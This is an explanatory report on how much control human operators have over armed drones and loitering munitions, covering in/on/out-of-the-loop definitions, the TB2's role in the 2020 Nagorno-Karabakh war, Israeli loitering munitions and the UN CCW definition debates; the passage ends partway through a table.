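# How Much Control Human Operators Have over Armed Drones in Recent Wars

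## What does "in the loop" mean for an armed drone?

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew on board that either carries weapons or is itself a weapon. The United States first fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator drone in February 2001 and sent armed Predators to Afghanistan later that year. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), a study by Barrie, Ebert and colleagues for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, counted at least 20 countries with armed drones. These drones now range from large aircraft that can fly for more than a day to ones small enough for a soldier to carry in a backpack.

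Governments and manufacturers usually answer worries about these weapons by pointing to a person "in the loop", who decides on each attack or at least approves it. Critics doubt that this role is always real. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models of loitering munition, a kind of drone, and concluded that human control over particular attacks is potentially "more nominal than meaningful". Their wording draws on "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must have real, informed influence over each use of force, not just a formal role. Whether a drone meets any such standard depends on what its operator does, which varies greatly between weapons.

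### What happens after launch

A remotely piloted drone is a reusable aircraft that a person on the ground flies or directs over a data link. This link is a radio, satellite or cable connection that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. The drone releases a missile or bomb and then returns to base. The American MQ-9 Reaper works this way, and so does the Turkish TB2, which Azerbaijan flew against Armenian forces in 2020. The crew can watch a place for hours before they have to decide whether to fire.

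A loitering munition has a built-in warhead. It flies to an area, circles there, and dives into a target, destroying itself. The person who launches it may know what sort of thing it will hit (a tank, say, or a radar) without knowing which one, where or when. The models in Bode and Watts's catalogue for use against people and armoured vehicles can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and reach between 5 and 50 kilometres, so the situation on the ground can change a good deal between launch and strike. Journalists often call these weapons "kamikaze drones". Barrie and colleagues use "direct-attack munition" instead, because a drone is normally designed to return.

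An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it using live video from a camera in the nose, often straight into the target. It gives its operator the most manual control of any of these weapons. The pilot keeps that control only while the data link works, and jamming can block the link with radio noise in the final seconds of flight.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The term describes how a weapon operates, so any of these aircraft could qualify with the right sensors and software. The usual example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Its operators send it to an area, where it searches for radar signals that match a stored list. When it detects a match, it can home in and strike without supervision. As Bode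 and Watts note, nobody outside the armed forces concerned can verify when operators have used the Harpy in this mode, so it is better evidence of what such a weapon can do than of how armies have used it.

### The steps of an attack

"Who controls the drone?" has no single answer, because an attack consists of several tasks and a different hand can be on each.

| Step | A person may... | Software may... |
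|---|---|---|
| Search | steer the camera over an area | fly a set pattern and scan with sensors |
| Detect | notice a shape or movement on the screen | flag an object in the sensor data |
| Identify | judge what the object is and whether the law allows an attack on it | compare it with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target |
| Decide | choose to attack this target now | attack whatever matches, within limits that people set earlier |
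| Aim | mark the target and keep it in the sights | lock on and follow it |
| Release or dive | fire the missile, or steer the drone in | fire or dive without a further command |
| Abort | call off an attack already under way | break off when the target's signal disappears |
| Assess | study the video to see what the weapon hit | compare images from before and after |

Flying is the task that people have most readily handed over to computers. Steve Gitlin, then chief marketing officer of the American maker AeroVironment, said of its loitering munitions in a 2020 interview that "the operator is not flying the aircraft". The operator points out what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies there and keeps the camera on it. The Polish Warmate can also follow a route or circle an area automatically. A drone can fly itself while a person still picks the target and controls the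 attack, and most loitering munitions work this way, if their makers' descriptions are right.

An operator may instead fly the drone by hand until the last part of its attack, when terminal guidance software takes over and steers it to a target the operator has marked.

The Harpy and the Harop, a later Israeli loitering munition, both fly themselves to a waiting area and circle, but they give a person different amounts of control over the attack. The Harop has a video camera and a two-way data link. According to its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, an operator selects the target from the video, orders the attack, and can abort it and try again. Bode and Watts count four points at which the Harop's operator can exercise control: choosing the area, changing the flight path, inspecting the target, and calling off the dive. With a Harpy in its autonomous mode, a person chooses only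 the area and the kinds of radar to look for. The Harpy can also break off an attack and go back to circling, but it does so when it loses the radar signal, whereas a Harop operator can abort because a civilian has walked into view.

Identifying targets is the hardest step to hand over to software. In 2023, target recognition software, which finds and classifies objects in sensor data, worked reliably mainly on large, distinctive objects such as tanks and radar installations, and it performed worse with clutter, bad weather and decoys. But whether a person is a lawful target depends on the situation, and a target profile can only approximate what its user means to hit. Better sensors and software will raise the recognition rate, but it is less clear that they can replace human judgement about who is a lawful target.

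Software can enter at so many points that saying a drone "uses AI" conveys almost nothing about control. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) made this complaint about military debates generally in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They wanted people to name the particular system and its task, because a program that recommends targets to headquarters staff raises different problems from one that guides a weapon over the last stretch after its operator loses contact. A weapon that is autonomous throughout an engagement raises different problems again, and a good objection to one of these systems may not apply to the others at all.

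### In, on and out of the loop

"In the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are shorthand for a person's role in an attack. A person is in the loop when each attack needs that person's approval, so the weapon doesn't attack if the operator does nothing. A person is on the loop when the weapon will attack unless someone who is watching stops it, so the attack can go ahead simply because the operator is distracted or overloaded. Out of the loop means that no person can intervene after launch.

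Bode and Watts draw these lines differently, using a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting the attack. One level down, a person chooses from a list of targets that the system has generated. Both count as *in* the loop. The scale classes a person as *on* the loop if they approve an attack on a target the system has identified, or if they have a set time in which to veto an attack. By the definitions in the previous paragraph, approving a target found by the system is *in* the loop, since the weapon cannot go ahead without that approval. Most manufacturers likewise advertise their loitering munitions as "human-in-the-loop" because an operator authorises strikes on targets the system has designated.

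Phrases like "out of the loop" describe whether a person can still stop an attack, not who chose the target, so a weapon can be out of the loop without being autonomous. Suppose an FPV pilot marks a particular truck, the link fails, and terminal guidance completes the attack. Nobody can intervene after the link fails, but a person chose the truck. A weapon with a supervisor "on the loop" may be more autonomous, because its software picks the target and would continue the attack if the supervisor did nothing.

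### Control loops and information loops

The word "loop" blurs a more basic distinction, between controlling a machine and being told what it is doing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to engineering work on remotely operated machines, where information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors. A person who takes the controller's place is in a control loop, where a human action changes what the machine does. In everyday speech, "keep me in the loop" means something much weaker. A colleague who asks for it wants to be told what is going on and does not normally expect to act. That colleague is in an information loop, where the person receives data but the outcome does not depend on any reply.

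Control over an armed drone, in any strong sense, requires both the ability to stop an attack and enough information to decide whether to stop it. If two operators watch the same video of a munition circling a village, one may be able to send it away, while the other has no working abort command or sees the video too late for a command to arrive before impact. Both are "in the loop" in the everyday sense, but only the first has any control. A third operator may have to approve the strike before the weapon can attack, but see only a box around a blurred shape, and so have very little information on which to base the decision.

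Wilson and colleagues write about automated decisions in general, in medicine and finance as much as in war. Their main complaint is that most such systems have no return path to the sensors and so contain no loop. Drones are a partial exception, because a pilot steering by live video is very close to the engineers' original picture of a loop. The complaint applies more strongly as software takes over finding and following targets, because the person's input then shrinks from continuous steering to a single yes or no.

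Their title is a play on "greenwashing" and refers to the use of phrases like "human in the loop" to present a system as favourably as possible. They point out that European law creates an incentive to do this, because certain rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a nominal human role can take a system outside the rules. Weapons makers have a similar incentive. States may one day restrict autonomous weapons, and Bode and Watts hesitate to put most loitering munitions in that category mainly because an operator must authorise each strike. A particular maker's claim of human control may still be true, but it needs support from evidence other than the maker's own marketing.

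Adding a person doesn't reliably improve the decision, either. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Those studies were not about weapons and can't show how a drone crew would perform, but they undercut the assumption that a human check is always a safeguard.

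A reader who sees "in the loop" in a press release therefore has to ask what the operator can see and which steps the operator performs. The reader also needs to know whether the weapon attacks only if the operator approves or attacks unless the operator objects, how long the operator has to respond, and whether an abort command still works during the dive.

### Automation and autonomy

Engineers sometimes distinguish automation from autonomy, though the public debate uses the words interchangeably. The roboticist Alan Winfield defines automation as "running through a fixed pre-programmed sequence of action". A drone that flies from one set of coordinates to the next is automated. An autonomous system senses its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action to reach a goal that people gave it.

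The distinction between automation and autonomy is hard to apply. The Harpy searches an area and selects one radar out of several, which looks like autonomy, but it does so by a simple rule, which is to attack if the signal matches the list. A manufacturer could plausibly call that automation. Bode and Watts observe that some participants in the debate prefer the term "automation" because it suggests something familiar and predictable. They doubt that a sharp boundary is worth looking for and write of "sensor-based systems" instead. That seems right for the question of control, since a fixed rule can pick a target without a person just as a learned one can.

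Definitions of an autonomous weapon differ even more widely. Barrie and colleagues define it as a weapon that, once deployed, carries out a mission in a complex environment with no human support, locates and categorises legitimate targets, and can abort if civilian casualties would be disproportionate to the military advantage. A Harpy falls far short of this definition. Under it, autonomous weapons do not exist yet, so a government can oppose them without giving up any weapons it already has.

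The states discussing these weapons in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), use a less demanding definition. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the CCW's expert group, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator stepping in to carry out any of those tasks. The machine doesn't have to make legal judgements, and a Harpy would qualify.

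Delegations disagreed even over single verbs in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces an earlier draft that referred only to a weapon that can "select and engage" a target after activation. Delegations were still debating a revised definition in September 2025, as Varella (2025) recorded in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The group's Chair then restored "identify" and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, added a sentence to address the fear that the extra verb would narrow the definition. The fear is understandable, because a state could argue that the operator who loaded the target profile had already identified the target, and that its weapon was therefore not autonomous. Under the added sentence, an operator's setting of target parameters does not exclude a weapon from the definition.

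According to a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the Chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The Chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon that chooses targets within a class can still meet the definition. Bode and Watts write that many loitering munitions on sale appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets unaided. If so, these weapons could meet the definition even if their operators approve every strike.

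Israel and Türkiye both make loitering munitions that a wide definition might cover, and both pressed for limits. According to another United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate told the group of concerns about the ambiguity and "potentially broad scope" of earlier wording. Türkiye said on record that the text's references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Nigeria, by contrast, called the definition clear and technologically neutral, according to a United Nations transcript, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to reduce its scope in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The group's Chair told a later United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text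 on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries backed the text. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition is descriptive and leaves future understandings open.

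## What did TB2 pilots control in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war?

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous territory in the South Caucasus, inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders. In 2020 most of its people were Armenian, and Armenian forces had held it and the districts around it since an earlier war ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. Whelan writes in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War* that the first push, in the north, was a diversion. The main advance came in the south. Armenian forces lost the hilltop town of Shusha on 8 November, and a ceasefire two days later ended the 44-day war largely on Azerbaijan's terms.

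Only Azerbaijan flew armed drones in this war. The TB2, which drew the most attention, is a light aircraft made by the Turkish company Baykar. It has a 12-metre wingspan and can stay up for more than a day and carry four small guided munitions. Azerbaijan bought its TB2s only months before the fighting, and estimates of how many it had vary. EVN Report, an Armenian magazine, cites estimates of six and of "ten or more", while Times Aerospace's *Azerbaijan exercises with Turkish drones* says it bought 24.

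### One strike, step by step

Azerbaijan released dozens of strike videos during the war but said little about how its crews worked, so an account of a typical strike has to combine evidence about the equipment with some inference about what the crews did.

The crew sits in a truck-mounted shelter called the ground control station. Baykar's current product description, *Bayraktar TB2*, lists separate consoles there for a pilot, a payload operator and "image exploitation". The names suggest that the pilot is responsible for the aircraft while the payload operator works the camera and the laser. This assumes that the stations used in 2020 had the same layout.

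The TB2's computers did most of the flying. An older BayraktarTech description lists fully autonomous taxiing, take-off, landing and cruise, and the trade publisher Shephard Media describes the same functions. The pilot presumably set a route and changed it when the crew wanted to look somewhere else. The pilot may well have had less influence over what the weapon hit than anyone else in the shelter.

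The camera is one of the best-documented parts of the TB2, because Armenian forces recovered one. According to EVN Report, Armenia's defence ministry displayed a downed TB2 on 20 October 2020 and identified its remotely controlled camera as a model from the Canadian firm Wescam. Canada had suspended the relevant export permits two weeks earlier, after allegations that its technology was guiding strikes in Nagorno-Karabakh. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) describes how drones searched an area at length with cameras that worked in several parts of the spectrum, and found vehicles that Armenian troops had hidden in small woods or under camouflage nets. Hecht adds that a drone pilot can survey the ground calmly from an office and swap with someone fresh. These are good conditions for examining a target, but they don't show how carefully any particular crew examined one.

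A person probably identified the targets, though this is inferred from Baykar's marketing. The company advertised the TB2's automatic take-off and landing, and would have had good commercial reason to advertise automatic target recognition too if the aircraft had offered it. Baykar presented that function as new in 2025, on a later model. It is less clear who made the final decision to strike. Baykar now sells a system that lets several users watch a drone's video live, so a commander elsewhere could approve a strike. There is no public information on whether Azerbaijan's forces worked that way in 2020.

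There is physical evidence for the next step, laser marking. When Armenian forces shot down another TB2, they photographed unexploded MAM munitions with the wreck, according to *Karabakh displays one more Bayraktar drone with unexploded missiles* (2020). The MAM is a small laser-guided bomb from the Turkish company Roketsan. It does not choose what to hit, but steers towards the reflection of a laser that the drone shines on the target. Somebody or something has to keep the laser on the target while the bomb falls. A payload operator may have done this by hand, or may have marked the vehicle once and let tracking software hold the laser there.

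The crew almost certainly gave the command to release the bomb, but the evidence is indirect. No published description of the 2020 aircraft mentions automatic release. After release, a crew can in principle still make the bomb miss by moving the laser spot off the target, though it is unclear whether an Azerbaijani crew ever did. The TB2 stays overhead with its camera running, so the crew can see what the bomb hit, as far as the video allows.

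### Who sat at the controls?

Turkey supplied the aircraft, and its military advisers helped train Azerbaijani operators shortly before the war, according to Barrie and colleagues. *The Role of Turkish Drones in Azerbaijan's Increasing Military Effectiveness*, an article in the journal *Insight Turkey*, says Turkey also provided a complete doctrine for drone warfare, and cites observers who thought senior Turkish officers had advised on Azerbaijan's plans and command. Some people believe that Turks flew the missions.

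The most specific evidence that Turkish crews operated Azerbaijan's TB2s comes from the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. It cited Russian intelligence sources who said that around 20 Turkish drone operators were at Dollyar airfield in Azerbaijan in July and August 2020. EVN Report noted that the military analyst Rob Lee also thought Turkish crews operated the TB2s. Small Wars Journal's *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh* calls it "very hard to believe" that Azerbaijani operators learned to use such aircraft so quickly.

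This evidence is not conclusive. The *Kommersant* report relies on unnamed officials of a state allied with Armenia, and it describes the months before the war, when Turkish operators could have been there to teach. The argument from the timetable is also weaker than it seems. In Yeni Şafak's *Azerbaijan’s Aliyev reveals secrets of role played by Turkey’s Bayraktar drones* (2021), Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said that the country had started buying drones more than ten years earlier. Its forces already flew several Israeli models, and crews who had worked with a camera turret and a data link would already have had some of the skills needed for a new aircraft.

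On 30 January 2021, after the war, Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar's technical director, posted a video of Azerbaijani personnel receiving certificates for a course on attack drones. Armen Petrosyan, an Armenian political scientist, concluded from it in Panorama.am's *Armen Petrosyan* (2021) that Azerbaijan had had no specialists of its own during the fighting. The video doesn't establish who operated the drones in the war, because these personnel could have been a second group of trainees, or they could have trained before the war and received their certificates after it.

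Official statements don't help much either. When Aliyev first acknowledged the Turkish drones, in October 2020, he described them as "owned by the Azerbaijan military", Soylu reported in *Turkish armed drones used against Armenia, Azerbaijan confirms*. That doesn't establish who flew them. An interviewer from the Italian channel Rai 1 later asked him about Syrian mercenaries and about Turkish troops and military aircraft in Azerbaijan, but did not mention drone crews. Aliyev called such accusations unfounded, according to *President Ilham Aliyev was interviewed by Italian Rai 1 TV channel*, published by Azerbaijan's State Migration Service.

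The claim that Turks flew the strikes is plausible but unproven. If true, it would matter a great deal for Turkey's responsibility for the war but less for the question of human control, because both sides assume that a human crew directed the aircraft and dispute only the crew's nationality.

### What the loss figures can and can't show

Most of the public evidence about what the drones hit comes from Oryx (2020), a blog that collected photographs and videos of destroyed and captured equipment. Where they could, its contributors recorded which weapon destroyed each item, such as a TB2, a loitering munition or a Spike anti-tank missile. Using the October 2021 version of Oryx's data, Hecht counted 563 Armenian items that drones had certainly destroyed, or about 13 for each day of the war. These items made up three quarters of the destroyed equipment in his photographic sample.

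The photographs cover nearly 60% of the total that Aliyev claimed for all weapons together. Drones therefore account for at least about 45% of what Azerbaijan said it destroyed, if its claim is accurate. When Hecht assumed that drones had destroyed three quarters of the whole claimed total, the rate rose to about 22 a day, which he still did not consider overwhelming for a war between two armies.

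The true share may be lower than three quarters. Drones film their own attacks and artillery doesn't, so photographs and videos will overrepresent drone strikes. Azerbaijan's crewed aircraft also flew more than 600 missions, according to Scramble's *Combat missions of the Azerbaijani Air Force in the Second Karabakh War*, and there is little evidence of what they hit. But Hecht thinks drones probably hit most of the trucks and other unarmoured vehicles without strike footage, because their wrecks lay some way behind the front, where artillery was unlikely to have targeted them.

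Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who write for Oryx, give a total of 641 targets, crediting 567 to TB2s and 74 to loitering munitions. Most of the difference from Hecht's 563 probably comes from about 85 jeeps, vans and similar vehicles, which Hecht set apart because Aliyev's summary did not include them.

Much higher figures are suspect. John Antal wrote in European Security & Defence that videos confirmed drone strikes on as many as 185 Armenian tanks, all of them destroyed, but Oryx has evidence of only 146 tanks destroyed by *any* weapon. Azerbaijan's wartime claims were also inconsistent. By 7 October it had claimed 61 air-defence targets, and on 9 October it cut the total to 27. In *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020), the Dupuy Institute urged "considerable caution" even with Oryx's list, because people far from the war had compiled it from footage.

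The worst limitation for judging human control is that Azerbaijan published only its successes. Hecht points out that its videos never show a miss. They also don't show how often crews misidentified something, or examined a possible target and decided not to fire. The videos therefore can't be used to tell a crew that rejected half the vehicles it examined from one that fired at everything.

The counts also leave out strikes on people, although Azerbaijan used TB2s against individuals as well as equipment, according to PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs. Oryx's main list covers equipment, and Oryx (2021), a separate list of TB2 strikes in several wars, explicitly excludes hits on personnel. The separate list also includes some losses that TB2s did not film, which it attributes to drones based on accounts from witnesses on the ground.

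The photographs give a rough idea of what drone operators had to identify. Artillery made up 38% of the equipment that drones destroyed, trucks 28%, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22%. Most of these strikes hit guns, reserves and supplies behind the front line. A howitzer in a gun pit is hard to mistake for anything else, but civilians also drive trucks, so identifying a military truck on a mountain road may depend on knowing where it has come from and what it is carrying.

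### When the TB2 was only watching

A video filmed by a TB2 may show a strike by another weapon. Hecht found that TB2s had filmed the vast majority of the published strike videos, including some in which a loitering munition made the attack. In the other videos, he could not tell how often the TB2 had fired and how often it was "merely the spotter". Some of Oryx's labels reflect the same difficulty. They attribute the loss of one tank to "TB2 and artillery" and the loss of another to a TB2 and a Spike missile.

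Spotting was a large part of the TB2's job. Times Aerospace describes TB2s finding targets for artillery, rockets and loitering munitions. Aliyev told an interviewer that several TB2s were constantly in the air, and that coordinating them with artillery and aviation took "great professionalism and skill". In remarks published by the Azerbaijani news agency APA, he also said that commanders kept the single-use Harop for large and strategic targets and hit armoured vehicles mainly with TB2s.

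Hecht gives an example of how this could work. Armenia had only about six Tor air-defence vehicles, the one type it owned that seriously threatened the drones. An Azerbaijani drone watched one from a safe distance until the vehicle folded its antenna and drove into a garage. Several loitering munitions then hit the building.

Using the TB2 as a spotter makes it harder to say who controlled an attack. When a TB2 drops its own bomb, one crew can find, identify and mark the target, then release the weapon. When it spots for another weapon, its crew may find and identify the target while a gun crew or another drone's operator attacks it, and the attackers may have to trust the coordinates they are given. People are involved at every stage, but possibly no one person both sees the target and fires the weapon.

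### The An-2 decoys

Azerbaijan's simplest uncrewed aircraft in this war was the Antonov An-2, a Soviet biplane designed in the 1940s and used mainly for spraying crops. Azerbaijan sent An-2s towards Armenian lines as bait. When air-defence crews switched on their radars or opened fire, they revealed their positions, and drones or artillery could attack them. In 2021 a colonel in Azerbaijan's State Border Service confirmed that the An-2s had exposed Armenian air defences, including S-300 missile systems, from the first day (Report.az, *Azerbaijan uses AN-2 planes to locate Armenian S-300 missiles in Karabakh war*, 2021).

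Accounts differ on how the An-2s flew without a crew. Barrie and colleagues write that pilots took off, pointed the plane in the right direction and parachuted out. Fogel and Mathewson (2021), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought engineers had probably fitted autopilots. They dismissed the parachute story because there were "no credible reports" of it.

Reports of uncertain credibility that pilots had bailed out of An-2 biplanes had appeared as early as 3 October 2020. That day, DefenseMirror's *Azerbaijan Used "Unmanned" Bi-planes to Locate Armenian Air Defence* (2020) relayed a Russian website's account of pilots who strapped the controls in place with belts and then jumped. *Fresh footage reveals Azerbaijan's tactic behind AN-2 deployment* (2021) describes better evidence, a video that Azerbaijan's defence ministry and border service released eight months after Fogel and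 Mathewson's article. It shows two pilots jumping from an An-2 during the war.

The video shows that crews bailed out on at least one flight, but it doesn't prove that they did so on every flight. Turan (2021), an Azerbaijani news agency, reported that the border service had converted its An-2s to remote control, and Mitzer and Oliemans also describe conversions, some armed with four unguided bombs. According to Middle East Eye, an Armenian military spokesperson saw no pilot eject from an An-2 that Armenian forces shot down, but this is consistent with either method, since a pilot with a parachute would already have jumped. Azerbaijan may have used both remote control and pilots who bailed out.

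The disagreement does not much affect the question of autonomy. A belt around the controls or a basic autopilot can hold a plane on its heading but cannot pick a target, and a remotely controlled An-2 would have had a person steering it. Evidently, an aircraft could fly with nobody on board in 2020 without artificial intelligence.

### What jamming did to the drones

A TB2 that loses its data link may stay in the air on autopilot, but its crew can't attack with it. Jamming is therefore a rough test of how much the drones depended on people. The Armenian side had Russian jamming equipment, but reports conflict on how well it worked.

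Movses Hakobyan, Armenia's chief military inspector during the war, said afterwards that a Russian system had disrupted Azerbaijan's drones for four days before Azerbaijan adapted and resumed its strikes. He did not explain whether the drones crashed, turned back or merely became harder to use. Hecht raises the possibility that the jamming only forced them "to maintain pilot control", in which case people had to do work that software would otherwise have done.

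Hecht also cites a press report that electronic interference brought down nine Azerbaijani drones when they flew too close to a Russian base in Armenia. That is hard to reconcile with Oryx's visual evidence, which supports only two TB2 losses in the entire war. Armenia said it had shot down more than 260 drones of all types, but Oryx could document less than a tenth of that number.

Mitzer and Oliemans judged two other Russian electronic-warfare systems "entirely incapable" of hindering the drones. Their account and Hakobyan's could both be right, since they concern different equipment, and four days of disruption in a 44-day war would still leave the drones largely unhindered. Hakobyan's account, if accurate, is modest evidence that the strikes depended on a working link to a crew, but jamming that interfered with satellite navigation could also have disrupted a drone that needed no crew.

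### Was this a war of autonomous drones?

The label "autonomous" comes from descriptions of how the TB2 flies. PISM called it "capable of autonomous flight", and the *Insight Turkey* article described an aircraft for "remote-controlled or autonomous flight operations". Both phrases are accurate, but neither refers to choosing targets. A reader who sees "autonomous" next to a list of destroyed tanks can easily conclude that software chose the tanks as targets.

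The word "unmanned" can be misread in the same way. Antal called this "the first war won primarily with unmanned systems", but wrote in the same article that a human still decides whether to attack in most cases, and treated human-out-of-the-loop attacks as something for the future. Hecht found no use of swarms, in which many drones coordinate with each other.

Under the definition in the CCW expert group's draft, a TB2 strike of the kind described above would not count as an attack by an autonomous weapon, because a person identified and selected the target. Human identification of the target is an inference, since no video can prove that a person rather than a program first noticed it. Still, everything that outsiders have established about the aircraft is consistent with ordinary remote control, and the case for greater autonomy rests on an ambiguous word. Azerbaijan's loitering munitions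 need separate treatment because some were better able to find targets themselves, but by Mitzer and Oliemans's figures, loitering munitions account for only about one in nine of the filmed drone kills.

The drones did not win the war by themselves. Azerbaijan admitted to at least 2,900 dead, which Hecht takes as proof that its ground troops had to fight hard against a determined enemy. According to Barrie and colleagues, bad weather kept drones to a minor role in the battle for Shusha, which decided the war. Hecht still thinks Azerbaijan could not have succeeded as it did without drones.

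### What Baykar has automated since

Five years after the war, Baykar's newer aircraft leave less for a crew to do. The TB2T-AI, announced in Baykar's *Powered by Artificial Intelligence and a Turbo Engine* (2025), has a turbo engine and three onboard computers for artificial intelligence. It can navigate by comparing the terrain below with the expected terrain, plan its own route, recognise a runway and land on it, and return to base automatically in an emergency. The Aviationist (2025) linked the TB2T-AI's resistance to electronic warfare to the TB2's heavy losses in Ukraine, where Russian jamming was far more effective than Armenia's had been.

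Most of these functions extend the TB2's existing ability to fly itself. Baykar has developed this ability furthest in the TB3, a larger related drone that operates from a ship. The TB3 first flew from the Turkish vessel *Anadolu* on 19 November 2024 (Jennings, *Türkiye flies TB3 UCAV from Anadolu aircraft carrier*), and by April 2025 Baykar was testing fully autonomous take-offs and landings on the ship's deck.

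Baykar says that the TB2T-AI can analyse targets "for detection and identification", a task that the TB2's crew almost certainly performed by eye in 2020. The announcement does not mention automatic weapon release. Euromaidan Press' *Russia jammed Turkey’s famous drone in Ukraine* says that the drone "can operate without human input", which is true of its flying but goes beyond anything Baykar has claimed about its weapons. If the crew still orders each strike, a human remains in the loop by the usual definition. But the software may now pick out and identify objects that a TB2 operator had to find in an unlabelled picture.

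Baykar's expendable weapons are gaining autonomy faster. Its Kemankeş, a small cruise missile, uses machine learning to evaluate targets, though the Hudson Institute expected that the first versions would not search for and acquire targets with the human out of the loop. In April 2026 the company demonstrated two newer attack drones, the K2 and the Sivrisinek, at Keşan in north-western Turkey. OECD's *AI-Enabled Autonomous Kamikaze Drones Demonstrated in Turkey* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, lists autonomous swarm navigation, target detection and "attack capabilities" among the features demonstrated. It does not specify whether a person had to approve each attack.

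## How much control do operators have over loitering munitions?

Loitering munitions accounted for only about one in nine of the filmed drone kills in Nagorno-Karabakh, but it is harder to tell who chose their targets than it is with the TB2, whose crew is already looking at the target when it drops a bomb. The crew of a loitering munition launches the weapon first and may pick a target hours later, or may let the weapon select one automatically. The crew's control depends mostly on the weapon's sensors and on whether a data link connects those sensors to a person. The Harpy and the Harop, both made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), differ in both respects.

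### The Harpy's crew decides before launch

Before launch, a Harpy crew sets the radar frequencies to search for and the search area, which can be up to 200 kilometres away. IAI advertises that armed forces can launch a Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location", which is useful against air-defence units that keep moving. The weapon can stay in the air for up to nine hours.

According to the military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by Bode and Watts, the person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, "but the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it targets".

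The best argument for this design is its narrow target profile. Few things transmit like an air-defence radar, so the Harpy doesn't have to tell an army truck from a farmer's. But its receiver detects only radio signals, so it can't detect a family sheltering beside the radar vehicle or people who have moved into the area since launch. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy breaks off an attack only when the signal disappears, so the enemy crew can stop it by switching off their radar, but the people who launched it have no way to stop it.

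Some Harpys may allow more control than this. Watts and Bode (2023) record in the companion to their study, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, that IAI developed a data link for the Harpy so that a person could designate targets remotely. A later version, the Harpy NG, can attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area if it can't find its main target. These fallback options give the crew more to decide, but they still decide before launch.

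### What the Harop's camera and data link add

The Harop, a larger weapon developed from the Harpy, carries daylight and infrared cameras. Its operator works in a control shelter, and an early FlightGlobal report described a satellite link that let the operator choose targets throughout the weapon's flight. The table uses IAI's descriptions to compare how each weapon attacks.

| Stage | Harpy in autonomous mode | Harop with an operator |
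|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The crew sets the area and the radar frequencies | The crew sets the area |
| Flight | The weapon flies itself | The weapon flies itself, and the operator can redirect it |
| Search | A receiver listens for matching signals | The operator looks through the camera |
| Choice of target | The weapon picks a radar that matches | The operator picks something on the video |
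| Dive | The weapon homes in on the signal | The weapon tracks the chosen target and dives |
| Abort | The weapon breaks off if the signal stops | The operator can call off the attack and try again |

Even the Harop steers its own dive. Once the operator has selected a target on the video, the weapon tracks it and flies into it, and the operator can only watch and, if necessary, abort. IAI presents the abort function as a way "to avoid collateral damage", but it works only if the picture is clear enough to show a civilian and the command arrives in time.

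Sources disagree about whether the Harop can also home in on radar. Airforce Technology, a trade website, lists an "anti-radar homing system" alongside the cameras. Watts and Bode list only cameras as the Harop's sensors, but they quote an analyst who calls it a weapon that "autonomously homes in on radar emitters". *HAROP* (2025), an IAI sales brochure, includes an electro-optical and infrared seeker in its list of highlights, but no radar seeker. Versions of the weapon may differ.

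The disagreement over whether the Harop has a radar seeker matters because, with one, it could perhaps attack as a Harpy does, without waiting for its operator. Bode and Watts suggest that the Harop may be technically able to strike without human assessment, even though its users currently keep a person in the loop.

IAI's Mini Harpy, a smaller weapon unveiled in 2019, combines the Harpy's ability to lock on to radars with the Harop's camera guidance, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Watts and Bode write that it can attack a transmitting radar autonomously, while a person guides it against targets that do not transmit. The radar seeker can also find a target and point the camera at it, so that the operator can look before approving the attack.

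An IAI executive said the company designed the Mini Harpy for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. When a radar crew transmits so briefly, an operator has very little time to inspect anything, which is a practical reason to use the autonomous mode. For a 50-kilogram munition with both kinds of seeker, IAI offers "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". The degree of human control over such a weapon depends partly on which mode the crew selects, and someone who examined the wreckage might not be able to tell which mode that was.

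### Azerbaijan's loitering munitions in 2020

Azerbaijan had three types of Israeli loitering munitions in 2020. The table gives the figures that Bode and Watts compiled, with stock estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Weapon | Maker | Estimated stock | Weight | Range | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | IAI | 50 | 135 kg | 200 km | 9 hours |
| SkyStriker | Elbit Systems | 100 | 35 kg | 100 km | 1 to 2 hours |
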